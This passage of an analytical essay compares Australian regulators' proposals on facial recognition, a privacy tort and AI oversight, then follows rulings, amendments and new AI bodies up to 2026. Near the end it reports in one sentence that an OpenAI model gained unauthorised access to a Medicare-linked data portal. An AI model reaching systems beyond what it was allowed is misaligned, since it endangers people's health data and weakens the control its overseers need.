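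Falk also wanted Parliament to extend the Act to small businesses and to require every organisation it covered to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. Those changes would cover corner shops but not state police, although the OAIC wanted state and territory privacy laws to offer protection equivalent to the federal Act's.

By the end of 2020, both agencies accepted that some uses of personal information should be illegal. Falk wanted the prohibitions in the Privacy Act or in binding rules made under it, and the Commission wanted a separate biometric law. The larger difference was that the Commission wanted high-risk systems switched off until the new law was ready, whereas Falk's prohibitions would begin only once they became law.

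### A right to sue

The two agencies were much closer on the statutory tort, which the Commission adopted as Recommendation 21. The Privacy Act protects information, but not all information that reveals something about a person. It covers only information "about an individual", which courts have to judge case by case, and in 2017 the Privacy Commissioner lost a Federal Court appeal on this point over metadata held by the telephone company Telstra. The Act also gives limited protection against intrusions on someone's body or home, and people could not sue an organisation directly for compensation when it breached their privacy.

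In 2014 the Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the federal government, had proposed a tort for two kinds of invasion of privacy. These were intrusion on a person's seclusion, such as secretly filming someone at home, and misuse of private information, such as publishing someone's medical records. The tort would have applied only to people who acted intentionally or recklessly.

Falk wanted a single tort covering all serious invasions of privacy, without requiring plaintiffs to prove a particular kind of fault. She gave the example of testing someone's body without permission, which might fit neither of the two categories. A clinic that carelessly left patient files online could also be liable. Courts would weigh free expression and other public interests when deciding whether a serious invasion had occurred, instead of leaving the defendant to raise them as a defence.

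Farthing and colleagues wrote that the Commission agreed with the OAIC that the tort should be comprehensive and cover intentional, reckless and negligent invasions by public and private entities. They cited Falk's December submission for the breadth of the tort, but not for the idea of creating one. Law reform bodies in Victoria and New South Wales had also recommended a tort, as had the national competition regulator. Many submitters supported Proposal 4, including the OAIC and the privacy regulators of those two states. Submitters who opposed it or were more cautious, including Amazon Web Services and the broadcaster SBS, raised concerns such as litigation, weaker innovation and threats to press freedom.

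The Castan Centre (2020) strongly supported the tort but wanted it to be narrower, with only companies and governments liable for negligence. Someone who thoughtlessly posted an embarrassing photograph of a friend would not be liable. This seems the better design, since companies can train their staff and buy insurance. Falk's version did not exempt individuals from liability for negligence, although the invasion would still have to be serious.

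The Commission was probably too hopeful in expecting the tort to be a barrier to intrusive, wide-scale surveillance. The hardware chain's customers can't sue over a scan they don't know about, and few would pay a lawyer even if they knew. The tort would be more useful to someone police had wrongly stopped, who would at least know that something had happened.

### Expertise without a new AI regulator

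Recommendation 22 proposed an AI Safety Commissioner to build regulators' technical capacity, monitor and investigate trends in AI, advise policy makers, and issue guidance to government and business. Here the Commission quoted the OAIC at length. The OAIC had said that regulators needed technical expertise to enforce the law as AI spread, and that a new body could be "a central source" of it. The OAIC still saw merit in the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a model.

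The first of the four tasks closely matches the OAIC's request, but Farthing and colleagues cite the Australian Academy of Science and Access Now for the same suggestion.

The Commission also decided that Australia did not need a dedicated AI regulator. The OAIC had warned in 2019 that a new regulator could duplicate its powers, but the Commission gave a different reason: AI is a cluster of technologies with almost limitless uses, and regulating particular uses would work better than regulating AI as such. It cited Access Now, the Commonwealth Bank and an individual submitter, not the OAIC, for the view that the new office should not become a regulator. Access Now and the bank had taken opposite sides on the moratorium, so this view had support well beyond the OAIC, which had its own powers to protect.

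The proposed office also differed from the OAIC's British model, a centre with no statute of its own. Under Recommendations 22 and 23, it would be an independent statutory office, adequately funded, wholly or mainly by the government. It could be a new body or part of an existing one. It would have to consider how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people, and draw on diverse expertise, including through an advisory council.

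The AI Safety Commissioner would also not promote the economic benefits of innovation, which the Commission thought many companies already had good commercial reasons to do. This answered the objection of Lindsay, Clarke and Greenleaf, who had warned in 2019 against having one organisation both oversee AI and promote innovation. In the example of the lender that scores applicants from their shopping records, the AI Safety Commissioner could teach the OAIC's investigators how the model worked, but the OAIC would still decide whether the lender had broken privacy law.

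## What happened to the proposals after 2021

No Australian government appears to have adopted the moratorium on high-risk facial recognition or passed the broad biometric law that would have ended it. In October 2024 the Australian Human Rights Commission, in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), told the federal industry department that a moratorium was "still needed". It added that most of the 38 recommendations in its 2021 report had not been implemented, and it mentioned no formal government response to them.

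### A narrow face-matching law and an unused model law

In December 2023 Parliament passed one narrower law, the Identity Verification Services Act, which governs the federal systems that check faces against passport and driver licence photographs. It generally allows one-to-one matching with the person's consent, and confines one-to-many matching to protecting people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers. This strict limit applies only to the government's own matching services, so it does not cover a shop or state police force that runs its own cameras and watch list.

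Santow kept working on the broader law after he left the Commission. In September 2022 his group at the University of Technology Sydney, the Human Technology Institute, published an outline of a model law. Under this law, anyone who developed or deployed a facial recognition system would have to assess its risk to human rights and register the assessment publicly. The duties would grow with the risk, and the law would prohibit high-risk uses, with some exceptions. The institute suggested the OAIC as the regulator.

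The model law was a sensible compromise between the two agencies, since it combined the separate statute the Commission wanted with an existing enforcer. The Commission gave it in-principle support in 2024, but no government appears to have turned it into a bill. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* consultation paper describes the federal government's latest privacy package, which has roughly 40 proposals, none of them for a facial recognition law.

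### Four rulings on facial recognition

The OAIC began to apply the Privacy Act to facial recognition. Falk ruled against the convenience store chain 7-Eleven and the American company Clearview AI within six months of the final report's release. Carly Kind, who became Privacy Commissioner in February 2024, ruled against the hardware chain Bunnings and the department store chain Kmart.

| Company | What it did | Ruling announced | Time since first use | Main order |
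|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Eleven | Took faceprints of customers who answered a survey on a tablet, from June 2020 | October 2021 | 16 months | Destroy the faceprints |
| Clearview AI | Let police search billions of photographs copied from the web, with Australian trials from October 2019 | November 2021 | About 2 years | Stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it held |
| Bunnings | Compared everyone entering more than 60 stores with a watch list, from November 2018 | November 2024 | 6 years | Do not repeat the practice |
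| Kmart | Scanned everyone entering 28 stores to catch refund fraud, from June 2020 | September 2025 | Over 5 years | Do not repeat the practice |

In all four rulings, the central breach was of APP 3, because the company had collected biometric information without valid consent. 7-Eleven took faceprints partly to detect customers who answered its survey repeatedly. Falk thought this did not justify collecting them, and that customers had not consented simply by walking past a notice.

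Clearview was a harder case because it argued that Australian law did not apply to it. Falk found that the Act did apply and that the company had collected the photographs by unfair means. In May 2023 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal agreed that the Act applied and that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent. The company dropped its challenge that August, which left Falk's order in force. A year later Kind announced that the OAIC would take no further action against Clearview, so the office never asked a court to enforce the order.

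Officers from the Australian Federal Police and several state forces had tried Clearview's software. In December 2021 Falk found that the federal force had broken the privacy code for federal agencies by failing to do a privacy impact assessment. She had no power to make a similar finding about the state forces, an example of the gap in coverage that the Commission wanted governments to close.

Bunnings had more success than Clearview on review. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which had replaced the earlier tribunal, overturned Kind's main finding. It held that Bunnings did not need customers' consent because an exception for dealing with serious unlawful activity applied. Bunnings staff faced violence and theft, and the system almost immediately deleted the faces of customers who matched nobody. The tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly told customers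 about the scanning (APP 5) and had fallen short on governance and its privacy policy (APP 1).

After the Bunnings ruling, other shops with a serious crime problem may now be able to scan every customer without asking, as long as they tell customers and have assessed the risks. Kmart could point to the same exception, though its reason, refund fraud, looks weaker than the violence at Bunnings. The OAIC updated its advice to shops in August 2026. *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces* (Dino, 2026) reports that the advice explains consent, the statutory exceptions and the governance the office expects of companies.

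The OAIC was right that existing law had force. It applied to an overseas company that did not want to be regulated, and it produced orders to stop and to delete. The Commission's complaint that the law had not been an effective brake also holds up fairly well, mostly because enforcement came late. The OAIC opened its investigations into Bunnings and Kmart in July 2022, after the consumer group Choice had publicised the cameras. Kmart then switched its system off, which suggests that an investigation can stop a practice before there is any ruling. But by then Kmart had been scanning customers for two years and Bunnings for at least three. None of the four companies paid a penalty.

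A moratorium on facial recognition would have come earlier, but it might not have covered the shops. A faster and better-funded regulator would probably have done more for the shops' customers, though it would have done nothing for people whose faces state police had searched.

### The 2024 amendments

In late 2024 Parliament passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act, which has allowed people to sue for serious invasions of privacy since 10 June 2025. Both agencies had wanted a statutory tort, but this one is much narrower than the one Falk proposed. It follows the Australian Law Reform Commission's 2014 design and covers only intentional or reckless intrusion on seclusion or misuse of information. A clinic that carelessly leaves patient files online is therefore not liable under the tort, although it may still have breached the privacy principles.

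Parliament adopted Falk's position that courts should weigh the public interest when deciding whether a plaintiff has a case. It also added exemptions, including for journalism and for law enforcement bodies that reasonably believe an intrusion is necessary for their work. As a result, someone whom police wrongly stop after a false face match will often be unable to sue under the privacy tort.

The Act's other relevant change is a duty to disclose automated decisions. According to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, from 10 December 2026 an organisation must disclose in its privacy policy that it has arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely adds that, under the OAIC's guidance, the duty still applies when a person reviews the output. In this respect the duty is wider than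 the European rule on decisions based solely on automated processing, and close to the Commission's idea of AI-informed decision making.

It gives the person affected much less, however. Take the lender that scores applicants from their shopping records:

| What the applicant could get | GDPR, with exceptions | Australian duty from 10 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software is involved | Information given to her | A general statement in the privacy policy |
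| Meaningful information about the logic | Yes | No |
| A right to refuse a decision by software alone | Yes | No |

The Australian applicant has to find the policy, read it and guess that the general statement applies to her loan. The OAIC's survey had shown that few people read such policies. The duty will probably be more useful to journalists, consumer groups and the regulator, who can search many policies and question organisations about them. That has some value, especially given Choice's role in the retail cases, but it falls well short of the rights the OAIC raised in 2019.

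### The 2026 draft bill

The government released a further draft privacy bill on 31 August 2026 and took submissions until 18 September, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). Much of the bill resembles what Falk asked for in 2020. Under the bill, organisations could collect, use and disclose personal information only where that was fair and reasonable. Consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. The first four terms match the OAIC's 2019 description of valid consent.

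The draft would also help with the scoring model that never records that an applicant is diabetic. Under the Attorney-General's Department proposals, an organisation would "collect" sensitive information when it first used ordinary data as sensitive information, even if it never recorded the inference. The department's example is a company that uses someone's order of a halal meal to send them marketing about a religious festival. The proposals would cover a lender that deliberately marked down probable diabetics. It is less clear that they would cover a model based only on a correlation between buying test strips and missing repayments, because using data from which someone could infer an illness would not be enough by itself.

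Other parts of the draft are less ambitious. The right to erasure would apply only to large digital platforms, which are broadly online services with at least 2.5 million average monthly users in Australia or group revenue of $500 million. The consultation paper does not propose a general duty to do privacy impact assessments, a right to an explanation of an automated decision or an end to the small business exemption.

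The draft might even loosen the law on facial recognition. It would let organisations collect sensitive information from publicly available documents without consent, and the department counts photographs and social media posts as documents. Clearview's main breach was collecting from such sources without consent. A lawyer could argue that a face template isn't public just because it was made from a public photograph, and that the collection would still have to be fair and reasonable, a test that scraping billions of faces for police searches ought to fail. Still, in 2020 Falk had suggested a full or partial ban on scraping, so it is odd that the draft would remove one of the existing obstacles to it.

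The draft would also widen the exception that Bunnings used. The department wants it to cover serious "wrongdoing" as well as unlawful activity, whether or not the suspect works for the organisation. The department says the exception may support proactive monitoring before anyone has identified a specific offence. A shop would still need a reason to suspect serious wrongdoing and a reasonable belief that scanning was necessary. To form that belief, it would have to consider less intrusive options. But if Parliament passes this version, the OAIC will find it harder to argue that a shop must wait for evidence about a particular person.

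### Who should regulate AI

The two agencies again addressed the question of a regulator in 2024. On 5 September the industry department proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, meaning duties such as testing systems, managing data and telling people when AI is involved in a decision. It offered three ways to impose them: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that existing regulators would apply, or pass an AI Act with its own regulator.

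Falk's term had ended three weeks earlier, so the OAIC's submission was her successors' work. The OAIC, which described itself as "in many ways the default regulator of AI", preferred the framework law and repeated her warning about overlap with a separate regulator, now with examples. The proposed duty to manage data quality and security overlapped with APPs 10 and 11, and the duty to tell people about AI with APP 5. A single regulator would also need to understand privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law to supervise one guardrail.

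But it had become less confident in existing law, and accepted that amending each law separately would probably leave gaps and limit regulators to their current enforcement powers. It also asked for a strong body to coordinate regulators, citing a British forum of digital regulators with its own chief executive and staff. The forum is a better model than the departmental adviser the OAIC had favoured in 2019, because its members can enforce the law.

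The weakest part of the OAIC's submission was its argument that the harms of high-risk AI were not yet well understood and that the government could consider a new regulator later. When it made the submission, its investigations of Bunnings and Kmart had been open for more than two years. The OAIC also suggested using privacy codes to impose many of the guardrails, but it does not appear to have made such a code for facial recognition in the years it could have sought one.

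The Australian Human Rights Commission had changed its position more. It had decided against a dedicated AI regulator in 2021, but it now supported the AI Act and called the proposed regulator "a positive initiative", though not a sufficient one. It still wanted an independent AI Commissioner to train other regulators and educate the public, and it wanted the law to prohibit some uses of AI, such as social scoring.

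The government did not adopt any of the three options in full. Academics at the ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making, wrote in July 2026 that Australia had decided against mandatory guardrails. A series of new bodies took their place.

| Body | Position in December 2026 | Role | Power to penalise companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Operating | Tests advanced AI models, monitors risks, advises | None |
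| Office of AI | Set up in July 2026 | Coordinates federal agencies and designs AI standards | None |
| AI safety regulator | Announced in November 2026, awaiting legislation | Enforces safety and security duties on frontier AI companies | Planned |

The AI Safety Institute is the closest equivalent to the adviser that the Commission recommended in 2021. Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* reported in November 2025 that the institute would work directly with regulators, monitor emerging harms and give guidance to government and business. By mid-2026 it had begun testing frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. But it sits inside the industry department and is not an independent statutory office, so it looks more like the British centre that the OAIC admired, which also depended on ministers.

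The Office of AI has a different purpose. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in *AI in Australia's interests* as part of a national framework and placed it in his own department. Its standards, which the government expects to legislate in early 2027, largely cover data centres, including their power and water use, and the training of AI models. In *Government's artificial intelligence regulation needs human rights at the centre*, Lorraine Finlay, Santow's successor as Human Rights Commissioner, welcomed the announcement but wrote that an important element was missing. She wanted the framework to expressly include human rights and to consider whether people could understand and challenge decisions about them.

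The government listed automated decisions by federal agencies among its AI safety priorities that month and promised a framework to regulate them. The OAIC had already described work on such a framework in 2024, so progress has been slow.

The government then changed its position on regulation because an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator backed by significant penalties, as Xinhua reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies that build the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly.

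This is a regulator, which the Commission's proposed AI Safety Commissioner was not meant to be. As announced, though, it would supervise the developers of frontier models. It would have no obvious role when a bank scores a loan applicant, a shop scans its customers or a state police force searches a crowd, the kinds of cases that had concerned the Commission and the OAIC.

For the same reason, it would duplicate less of the OAIC's work than the body suggested in 2019, though some overlap is likely. If an AI system broke into a database of customer records, its developer might have to report the incident to the new regulator, while the company that held the records would have 72 hours under the draft privacy bill to report a data breach to the OAIC. Both agencies would then be investigating the same event, and the government has not yet published legislation that settles how they would divide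 the work.
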